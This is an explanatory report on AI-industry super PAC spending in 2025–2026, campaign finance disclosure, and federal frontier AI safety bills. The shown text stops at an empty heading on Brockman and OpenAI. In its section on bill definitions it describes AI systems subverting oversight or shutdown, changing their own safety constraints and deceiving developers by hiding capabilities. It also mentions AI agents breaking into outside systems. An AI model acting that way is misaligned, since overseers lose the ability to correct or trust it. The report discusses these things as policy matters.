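# Super PACs, industry money and federal AI safety legislation in the United States, 2025–2026

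## Super PACs, the federal bills and the question of influence

Two networks of political groups with money from the artificial intelligence (AI) industry spent heavily on congressional races in the US election cycle that ended in November 2026. They disagreed about how the federal government should regulate AI, especially frontier models, the most capable models of their time. During the same period, members of Congress wrote several bills on testing these models and keeping them under human control. None had become law by early December 2026.

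The larger network centres on Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it says "constrain" innovation and wants light federal standards to replace state laws. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its rival, Public First Action, calls for safety regulation and guardrails, and gets much of its money from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces how each group passes funds to partisan arms. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First Action funds the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. This report calls Leading the Future and its allies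 the light-regulation groups, and Public First and its allies the safety-aligned groups. AI companies or their executives fund both, so describing a donation as "industry money" does not show which side it supported.

### Campaign money and what the public can see

The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs to two court rulings in 2010. In January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend their own funds on election advertising. In March, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not cap contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, defines super PACs in *Types of nonconnected PACs* as committees that may accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions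 and other committees to pay for independent expenditures and other independent political activity. Unlike traditional political action committees, which may usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, super PACs may not give money to candidates.

An independent expenditure is spending on a message, usually an advertisement, that urges people to vote for or against a named federal candidate. The buyer must act independently of the campaigns, so in practice the two sides cannot discuss certain matters of strategy and timing. The law does not require the message to mention the donor's issue, and in 2026 many of the AI networks' advertisements did not.

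Super PACs must disclose their spending sooner than their donors. Under the rules in the FEC's *48-hour reports*, a committee that spends $10,000 on independent expenditures in one race must report it within 48 hours of the message going out, up to and including the 20th day before an election. After that day, the deadline is 24 hours, and the committee must file a new report for every further $1,000. Each report lists the payee, the amount, the purpose and the candidate supported or opposed, and the committee certifies under penalty of perjury that it acted independently. Super PACs report their donors monthly or quarterly, whichever they choose, according to the Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*. A voter who sees an advertisement in late October can therefore find out within a day which committee bought it, but may have to wait until after the election to learn who had recently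 given that committee money.

A 501(c)(4) group is a "social welfare" nonprofit. Its primary activity cannot legally be election work, though the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is Dark Money?* describes that limit as vague and almost never enforced. The group may give to super PACs and generally does not have to disclose its donors. If it buys election advertisements itself, it reports them to the FEC, so the public can see what it bought but usually not who funded it. The FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* records that, after a court decision in *CREW v. FEC*, the commission changed some disclosure requirements for groups that are not political committees, so these nonprofits may sometimes have to name a donor.

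The larger gap in disclosure arises when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC. Suppose a company gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4) group, the group passes $5 million to a super PAC, and the super PAC buys television time. The super PAC must name the nonprofit as its contributor, so the FEC's records show the airtime, the candidate and the nonprofit, but not the company. Sludge's *The Shell Game Donors Use to Hide Their Identities* (2026) uses the common term "gray money" for this, and found both parties relying on it. In the first quarter of 2026, the main Democratic super PAC for Senate races received 44% of its income through its own nonprofit, and its Republican counterpart received about 16%.

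The two AI networks differ in how much the public can learn about their donors. Think Big's filings list money from Leading the Future, which is itself a super PAC and discloses its donors in its own filings. Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings list money from Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with no such public donor filing. Anthropic's contribution is public knowledge because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit, and outsiders can see as little about its donors as about Public First Action's.

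### "Loss of control" and "evaluation" in a bill

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The bills differ widely on what counts as loss of control.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has the broadest definition. Its "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that goes against its instructions, changes its own safety constraints without authorisation, pursues unintended goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. Read literally, the first criterion would include a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. The bill has a separate term, "scheming behavior", for a system that deceives its developers or operators, for instance by hiding its capabilities.

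The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte, is much narrower. It counts a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk only if this could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The bill also lists "loss of control" among critical safety incidents but does not define it.

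The meaning of "evaluation" varies just as much. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy test the AI systems themselves. Expert teams would try to break a model's safeguards as an attacker would, and the department would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an incident such as loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a federally licensed private evaluator review whether the largest developers' safety plans, governance and monitoring are adequate, though the evaluator could include technical tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing of AI models. A House draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A member of Congress can favour one of these arrangements and oppose another,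 so a general statement of support for "AI testing" is weak evidence of how that member would vote.

### Why preemption became the price

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, became the main bargaining point because each side could give the other something it wanted. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Supporters of light regulation want one national standard, while supporters of stronger safeguards have little reason to give up these state laws unless Congress offers a federal law worth the exchange. Neither party could settle the matter alone, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

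President Trump first tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, and the debate had moved to Congress.

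According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal oversight with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would override state AI laws while putting a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. Other members rejected that trade. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause, and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described her November 2026 proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

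If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, which is not what the groups favoring light regulation want. A stalled federal bill is therefore a clear win for those groups only if it was stricter than the state laws or would have left those laws in place.

### Timeline

- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launched.
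- 29 September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill.
- December 2025: Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House published recommendations to Congress for a national AI framework, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places among the administration's moves away from the risk-centred policy of President Biden.
- 4 June 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the Obernolte–Trahan draft, along with a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
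- 23 July 2026: Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, Trahan among them, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- Mid-September 2026: Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted.
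- 3 November 2026: Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, with safety requirements for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives its main elements.
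- 2 December 2026: The same three members released a discussion draft of the text, in a statement that Targeted News Service carried.

### Four ways money could matter

The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on election money, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that such spending affects who can run, who wins and what the winners then support, and that lobbying continues this influence after the election. That may well be right, but it is a causal claim, and nobody can observe how likely Congress would have been to pass a bill on evaluation or loss of control if neither network had spent anything. Money could also have altered a bill's content, such as the reach of its preemption clause or the choice of who does the testing, without changing its chances of passing. The available evidence bears on the separate ways spending could have had either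 effect.

Super PAC spending may affect who wins seats in Congress. This would be supported if candidates backed by a super PAC network won competitive races more often than similar candidates without such help, and then voted differently than the rivals they beat would have. Victories in safe seats, where independent raters considered the result near certain, are almost no evidence of influence. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories, which is evidence against the light-regulation side having gained influence this way. The winners of November 2026 take their seats in January 2027, so apart from those who won special elections, they cannot have helped or hurt any bill before then.

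Deterrence can work sooner, even if the spender loses the race. A member who watches a network attack someone like Alex Bores, a New York state legislator whom light-regulation groups opposed in his run for Congress, may decide that AI safety is not worth the trouble. Signs of this would include cosponsors withdrawing or sponsors softening their bills after an attack, without another obvious reason. New sponsors who come forward after the attacks, particularly from competitive districts, are evidence against deterrence. But a member who never writes a bill leaves no record, so a lack of withdrawals or softened bills is only limited evidence that deterrence failed.

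A third possibility is that donations buy access, such as meetings, early sight of a draft, or a hearing for the donor's preferred wording. Lobbying reports can show that a company worked on a bill, and successive drafts can show whether the text moved closer to what it wanted. This isn't enough to show that donations mattered, because a leading AI company would get meetings in Washington without giving to a super PAC. The evidence would be stronger if donors got changes that comparable non-donors asked for and did not get. It would be weaker if drafts moved against a donor's stated wishes, or if sponsors accepted the same wording from non-donors.

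Finally, spending on advertisements might persuade voters that AI safety matters, or persuade politicians that it is a losing cause. The effect should then be stronger where AI advertisements ran than elsewhere. If opinion changes everywhere at once after a news event, or if the campaigns' advertisements never mention AI, that suggests the event caused the change. Spending may also backfire if voters come to resent the industry's money more than they worry about the rules it opposes.

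Spending and a bill's fate can be correlated even when the spending has no effect on the bill. Donors give more when they expect Congress to act, so heavy spending may follow a bill's prospects. Both may also respond to advances in AI itself. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, led her to support the preemption draft. That is a kind of influence by an AI company, but not through its election money. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for their vote after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and in the week after current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risk. The bills also faced obstacles other than election spending. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action on AI before the election recess, and that Trump was dismissing the urgency of federal rules. Either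 man's opposition could have held up a bill in September 2026 even if both networks had spent nothing.

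## What earlier research and the cryptocurrency campaign predict

Deterrence is the hardest kind of influence to find in spending records, because a group whose threat works never has to spend the money. Economists came to this idea through an older puzzle, which is why political donations are so small compared with the value of the policies at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) compares $192,000 of sugar industry contributions in 1985 with a policy worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. If donations bought policy at that price, companies should have given more, yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies did not even have a political action committee (PAC). The paper's explanation is that contributions buy very little, and that most donors give because they care about politics, much as they give to charity.

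### Threats that cost nothing

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) offers a different explanation. A group can spend little because most of its influence comes from the money it could spend. In the paper's model, two candidates compete for a seat, and an interest group cares about one policy but not about who wins. Voters dislike the policy, so a candidate loses votes by supporting it but can win votes with campaign money. The group first tells each candidate what it will give, and its offer to one can depend on what the other does. A candidate who refuses to support the policy may therefore lose a donation and face a better-funded opponent.

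Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate in return for her support, and would give $10,000 to her weaker opponent if she refused. Refusing would shift the balance of money against her by $12,000, so she supports the policy as strongly as if she had received $12,000. Her opponent already faces the $2,000 given to her. If he refused to support the policy, the group would raise her contribution to $10,000, so it gets $8,000 worth of support from him too. The group has spent $2,000 on support that would otherwise have cost $20,000.

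In the simplest version of the model, the most support the group can get from a candidate is M + a − b, where M is the most it can give to one candidate, a is the amount it actually gives her, and b is the amount it gives her opponent. Support is measured in the campaign money she would need to win back the votes she loses by supporting the group. If the group gives nothing, it still gets M from each candidate. Chamon and Kaplan show that giving nothing is its best strategy in a close race. In a lopsided race, it does better to give to the likely winner, who will probably make policy.

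They tested the model on PAC donations in US House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that supported both parties hardly ever funded both candidates in the same race. Even when the winner took 51% of the vote or less, only 7.4% of these PACs' money was two-sided, although standard models predict an even split. The same PACs gave about $182,000 to the average landslide winner and $133,000 to the average candidate in a close race. But a close race has two serious candidates, which weakens this comparison. Per race, these PACs gave more to close contests (about $266,000) than to lopsided ones ($185,000). A group that only wanted good relations with the next officeholder, and threatened no one, might also give this way.

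Direct evidence of threats is mostly anecdotal. Chamon and Kaplan describe how tobacco PACs cut the Democrats' share of their donations from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, after Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the industry. The cut may have been punishment, or the companies may have preferred the friendlier party.

The model's most useful result for the AI networks is that a group can use the same reserves to threaten every House member. In 1998, 11 sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in hand, the legal maximum they could give to one candidate. Together they could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House winner. Across 435 seats, that is a threat of $48 million, about 40 times what the sugar PACs gave in House races. The same dollars count 435 times because every member knows her own opponent could receive them. Independent expenditures have no legal maximum, so a super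 PAC's threat can be far larger. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that the court rulings of 2010 increased the influence of interest groups, even though a large group might now spend less than before.

The model has only one interest group and no primaries, and both omissions matter for AI. If a rival group would spend R to defend a candidate, the threat against her shrinks from M to roughly M − R. Threatening all 435 House members with the same money works only while few of them defy the threat.

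### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A group has $100 million, and an effective attack on one member of Congress costs $8 million, so it can attack 12 members. If 60 members sponsor an AI safety bill and the group chooses its targets from among them at random, each sponsor has a 20% risk of being attacked. Suppose an attack lowers a member's probability of winning by 5 percentage points, for example from 80% to 75%. The risk of an attack then lowers each sponsor's probability of winning by an average of 1 point (20% of 5). A member who thinks the bill will raise her chances by 2 points because voters like it should sponsor it.

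The cost to each member depends on how many others join her:

| Number of sponsors | Risk of an attack | Expected cost in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 100% | 5 points |
| 30 | 40% | 2 points |
| 60 | 20% | 1 point |
| 120 | 10% | 0.5 points |

If sponsoring is worth 2 points, members break even at 30 sponsors. With fewer than 30, each sponsor would do better to withdraw, and with more than 30, other members would do better to join. The same threat can therefore result in a bill with no sponsors or with all 60, depending on what members expect of each other. Introducing the bill with a large group of cosponsors on the first day is one way to avoid ending up with none.

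If the group announces that it will target one member and she believes it, her expected loss is the full 5 points, and she drops out. The other 59 face the remaining 11 attacks, so their expected loss falls slightly, to 0.93 points. The announcement therefore deters only her, unless nobody else is willing to lead the bill.

Announcing a rule is much more powerful. If the group promises to attack the first 12 sponsors, each of them would lose 5 points and gain 2, so nobody wants to go first. The bill never gets a sponsor, and the group spends none of its $100 million.

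Publicly naming a target, as Leading the Future did with Alex Bores, can also show members what an attack does. They don't know whether one takes 5 points or half a point off a candidate's vote share, so they will learn from the races they watch, and they will fear the next threat more if the target loses and less if the target wins. For the same reason, a group might carry out a threat that has already failed. Attacking a member who has sponsored a bill doesn't undo the sponsorship, so the $8 million is only worth spending for its effect on others.

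Real members differ more than the ones in the example. A member in a safe seat has little to fear in the general election but may fear a primary, and a retiring member faces neither. Some members may also give a small chance of a costly fight more weight than an expected-value calculation would.

### Does advertising change votes?

The size of the threat depends on whether campaign money can influence voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments and ran nine of their own. In these experiments, campaigns contacted some voters, usually chosen at random, and researchers compared how contacted and uncontacted voters voted or said they would vote.

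In general elections, contacting voters during the last two months had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. Earlier contact sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had faded when they measured again. Kalla and Broockman think this is because most voters follow their party and, by the autumn, have heard the arguments they care about.

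In primaries, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 4.51 points. Kalla and Broockman call the primary results clearly significant, but the interval they plot runs from −1.40 to 10.42, which includes zero. The average comes from only seven estimates, some very imprecise. The most precise, from a mail experiment, was 1.4 points. The evidence that money persuades more voters in primaries is suggestive, and the theory behind it is sensible, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

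None of the seven estimates for primary elections came from television or online advertising, on which super PACs rely heavily. For general elections, the meta-analysis includes only a few estimates for these media, and Kalla and Broockman say they have less evidence there for their best guess of zero effect. The experiments also don't cover other things a super PAC might do, such as discouraging a candidate from running or giving journalists a story.

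A very small effect can still matter in a close race. In an evenly matched contest where the uncertainty in each side's vote share has a standard deviation of 3 points, an advertising campaign that reached every voter and moved the vote by 0.13 points would change the probability of winning by just under 2 points. A shift of 0.55 points, the top of the interval, would change it by about 7 points. The 5 points in the worked example are therefore possible in a close general election, but pessimistic for the member under attack.

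### Access to members and their staff

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports the first randomised experiment on whether donors get better access to Congress. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend was a constituent who had given to political campaigns. The emails were the same except that those sent to a randomly chosen third of the offices described these people as "local campaign donors", while the rest described them as "local constituents".

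Donors and constituents were about equally likely to get a meeting, at 48% and 43%, but donors met more senior people. The member or chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations and in 2.4% of the others. For any senior official, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the numbers are small. The 12.5% represents eight offices and the 2.4% represents three.

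The email did not say that the donors had given to the member, and it named no amounts. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors probably get a hearing even more easily. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but the experiment did not test it. Donors may not get better access in other parts of government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The two results are compatible, because answering a records request is a legal process that leaves less room for favours than scheduling a member's meetings.

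Nobody knows what the meetings in Congress achieved. Only nine members cosponsored the chemical bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that these numbers provide little evidence about how access affects legislation.

### Contributions and votes in Congress

Researchers have studied votes much more often than access. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

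They also ran their own analysis of House members from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's rating of how often each member voted with business. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's rating by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a member with one from the other party changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member's ratings across years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

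Such comparisons can mislead in either direction. If donors give to members who already agree with them, money will seem to buy votes even when it does not. If they give to doubtful members and win some over, the recipients may still support the donor less often than members who needed no persuading, making money seem ineffective. Later reviews by Stratmann and by Roscoe and Jenkins, both from 2005, found evidence against the conclusion that money and votes are unrelated, according to Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*.

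Recent studies measure the influence of major donors by looking at what happens after they die, since members of Congress cannot plan for those deaths. In *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024) found that candidates who lost a top donor were less likely to win later elections, and that those who did win voted more closely with their party. The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain these effects, which seemed to come from the donor's fundraising and social networks. This suggests that public donation records show only a small part of a major donor's influence.

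Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) found that after *Citizens United*, the top 1% of donors tripled their share of campaign contributions and legislators' votes became more responsive to the preferences of the wealthy, especially on fiscal bills. They use donor deaths to argue that the contributions plausibly caused the change in votes. But if a donor's death also removes a network of contacts, as Battaglini and colleagues found, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from money.

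Research on final votes has a more basic limitation for AI safety bills. Good Authority's *How money talks in state legislatures* points out that bills come to a vote after long negotiations over their content, so studies of votes miss any influence donors had earlier. These studies may never detect a donor who gets a clause removed in committee or stops a bill from leaving it. There were also few final votes to study, because the AI bills stalled before reaching the House floor.

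### Fairshake and the crypto precedent

Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, was the model for the AI networks. The Campaign Legal Center says that AI donors are closely following the crypto industry's example. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. This method is almost exactly the strategy in Chamon and Kaplan's model, except that the money pays for independent advertising.

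Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and critic of the cryptocurrency industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Its network spent about $40 million on his 2024 race. When he lost, Fairshake took credit almost immediately, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Eight months later, in July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of the dollar. The Senate had passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour.

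Brown's defeat, after Fairshake spent $40 million against him, cannot explain why the law passed. The bill had eight more votes than the 60 it needed, so one more opponent would not have stopped it. Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 election, so Brown would have lost his committee chair even if he had kept his seat. It is also unclear whether Fairshake's spending defeated him, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points. Trump had also campaigned as a supporter of crypto, and the House had passed a broader crypto bill with 71 Democratic votes in May 2024, six months before Brown lost.

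Deterrence is a better explanation, if the money mattered at all. Some of the 18 Democrats may have voted for the bill because they feared being attacked as Brown was. The House vote in May 2024 does not rule this out, because Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary that March. Good evidence for deterrence would be Democrats with difficult elections coming who opposed similar bills before these attacks and supported them afterwards. The order of events alone is equally consistent with a new president and a new majority passing a bill they already wanted. The crypto industry's money probably helped, but it has not been shown to have caused the law.

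In 2026 Brown ran again, in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat. By White's count, the industry spent $64 million to stop him, and he won. Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost.

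Ten wins out of 18 is not much evidence that the money worked. A coin tossed 18 times would come up heads at least ten times about 41% of the time. The comparison is rough, because some primaries have more than two candidates and a super PAC may deliberately support an underdog. Ten wins could be a good result if Fairshake chose unusually hard races. Its record was better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent on competitive contests supported winners. Fairshake lost three out of four competitive general elections. This difference between primaries and general elections fits the research on persuasion, but there are too few races to confirm it.

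The 74 easy wins may still have had a purpose. White argues that Fairshake spreads small sums over safe races to reward loyal members and improve its win rate, and that much of its power in Congress comes from members' fear of its dominance. If so, the misleading win rate can help Fairshake as long as members believe it, and Brown's return should make Fairshake's next threat less convincing. His return is not evidence of what members believed in 2025, when they voted on the GENIUS Act.

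### Predictions for AI

AI differs from crypto in at least two ways that should weaken the threat of industry spending. The crypto industry had no rival with a similar budget, while the safety-aligned groups can pay to defend a member of Congress whom the light-regulation groups attack. Voters also feel more strongly about AI. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, although people who oppose data centers may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

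The theory and the crypto precedent suggest four predictions:

1. In competitive races, candidates whom an AI network supports should win only slightly more often than similar candidates without its money. Any advantage should be larger in primaries than in general elections.
2. If threats deter members, the early sponsors of safety bills should mostly be people whom an attack could hardly hurt, such as those who are retiring or have safe seats and no serious primary opponent. More members should come forward after a prominent target wins, and fewer after one loses.
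3. If money buys access, its effects should appear in the wording of drafts, such as the definition of a covered model, before they appear in votes.
4. Members should be less afraid of the AI networks than they were of Fairshake. If sponsors in competitive seats abandoned popular safety bills even though the safety-aligned groups had offered to defend them, this prediction would be wrong, and the light-regulation groups' threat would be stronger than their election results suggest.

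## Campaign finance filings: Leading the Future and other opponents of strict rules

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's design and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's campaign money tracker. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) put its fund at $100 million and reported that it would support candidates in both parties and align with David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, described the more aggressive aim of defeating candidates who favour stricter regulation.

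The state rules that the network wants Congress to override include those on consumer protection and liability. As summarised in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Preemption is compatible with some federal oversight of frontier models, so the network would have gained something from the Obernolte–Trahan draft but not from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

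### The donors

Almost all the money in the network's public filings came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC in January, covers the group's first months, from 15 August to 31 December 2025. It lists $25 million from an Andreessen Horowitz company and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity on 22 August, then $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna on 12 September. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026. Citation Needed later put Leading the Future's total at $75.1 million, the sum of these gifts, so the group seems to have received no significant donations after February.

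Some published totals are much higher. Koltai, for instance, put the money from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million. The extra $50 million equals what Andreessen Horowitz gave, and the FEC form makes it easy to count that money twice. In its 2025 report, Leading the Future entered $25 million under the firm's name, then listed the same money again as a $12.5 million "partnership attribution" under each founder. The report's total of $50.1 million in contributions counts that money once, but adding up every line gives a figure $25 million too high. The same mistake with the February money would produce the other $25 million.

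Two investors whom the group named as backers do not appear in that report. Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel, gave $500,000 in October 2025. His money must have gone to Think Big, because American Mission raised only $250,000 from outside the network. NOTUS (2026), citing the super PAC, also listed Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, among the main donors of 2025. If Lonsdale gave money that year, it went to another part of the network, perhaps a nonprofit that does not publish its donors.

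### From Leading the Future to the advertisers

Leading the Future gave its partisan arms, Think Big and American Mission, $5 million each on 15 December 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists another $5 million to each on 24 February 2026, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported a further $10 million to each in the second quarter. The payments total $20 million per arm, which matches the figure Koltai took from the filings just before the election.

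By then Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, so around $12 million had gone to recipients other than its two arms. Some of this covered running costs, which came to about $539,000 in 2025. Most of that went to Prusik Partners, a Nevada consultancy that supplied management, legal and website services. Another $89,000 paid for polling.

Citation Needed reports independent expenditures of $18.7 million by Think Big and $16.3 million by American Mission. An entry dated 2 July 2026 in its *Tech Influence Watch* shows that American Mission spent $252,901 on media placement and text messages to support Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Readers can trace that money to Leading the Future and its donors, but because Leading the Future pools its donations, nobody can tell whether Brockman or Andreessen Horowitz paid for a particular advertisement.

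Late in the campaign, the network added a third spending arm, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centers and began running advertisements in mid-October 2026. It spent $2.51 million, all in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Transformer. American Mission also supported her, bringing the network's total for Graham to $5.2 million. Building the Future had reported no income as of 30 September, so voters who looked up its donors when the advertisements started would have found none.

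In all, the network spent $37.6 million on 50 races:

- $18.8 million to support Republicans
- $10.6 million to support Democrats
- $8.2 million to oppose Democrats
- nothing to oppose Republicans

The network spent almost all of the $8.2 million opposing one person, Alex Bores, then a state legislator, so it ran no major attack campaign against a sitting member of Congress. If members feared the network, they were reacting to its campaign against Bores, to what Fairshake had done in 2024, or to the money the network had not yet spent.

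Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, and its latest filings showed $34 million still in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation for The Intercept. It ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

This restraint has at least two possible explanations. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts that a group that relies on threats will hold back money in close races. But campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the AI groups had realised how unpopular the technology had become. The network could also have stayed out of close races because it thought its help would embarrass candidates. Its heavy spending in South Carolina fits neither explanation well, since that race was competitive and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

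### Build American AI

Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, runs issue campaigns and what it presents as grassroots organising against stricter AI rules. An advertisement that criticises AI regulation without urging people to vote for or against a candidate is not an independent expenditure. The nonprofit can also keep its donors private, so it can campaign on a bill in Congress without the donations or the spending appearing in the super PACs' filings.

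Leading the Future's donations to Build American AI are public. The super PAC's report shows a donation of $500,000 on 9 October 2025, and there may have been more in early 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future sent about $13 million to affiliates in the first quarter, which is $3 million more than its two arms received. Build American AI is the most likely recipient of the difference, since it was the only other affiliate that Leading the Future had paid in 2025.

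This gap in the records matters more for federal legislation than missing details about a few election advertisements would. A member of Congress deciding whether to sponsor an evaluation bill may care as much about an issue campaign in her district as about an attack in the next election. The FEC's records will understate the pressure on her if much of the network's money went through the nonprofit.

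### The Delaware corporations

Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The corporations probably hide who received Leading the Future's money. If a committee pays a new corporation, which then pays the companies that make and place the advertisements, the public may see only the corporation's name. The legal question is whether naming such a corporation satisfies the rule that committees must report their payees. The corporations are unlikely to hide donors, because the donors that Leading the Future has named account for all of its $75.1 million in contributions.

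This arrangement could have an ordinary explanation. A consultant who works for both parties, for example, might want a separate company for each. But the arrangement makes it harder to check whether a super PAC is independent of the campaigns it helps, since one way to check is to see whether they use the same consultants. The amount is also large compared with the $37.6 million the network spent on candidates.

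The claim is still a watchdog's allegation, and the FEC may not agree with it. Even if it is correct, it has little bearing on whether the money influenced Congress. The filings do identify the super PACs' donors and the candidates they helped, and a member of Congress could feel threatened by an advertisement without knowing which company placed it.

### Brockman and OpenAI

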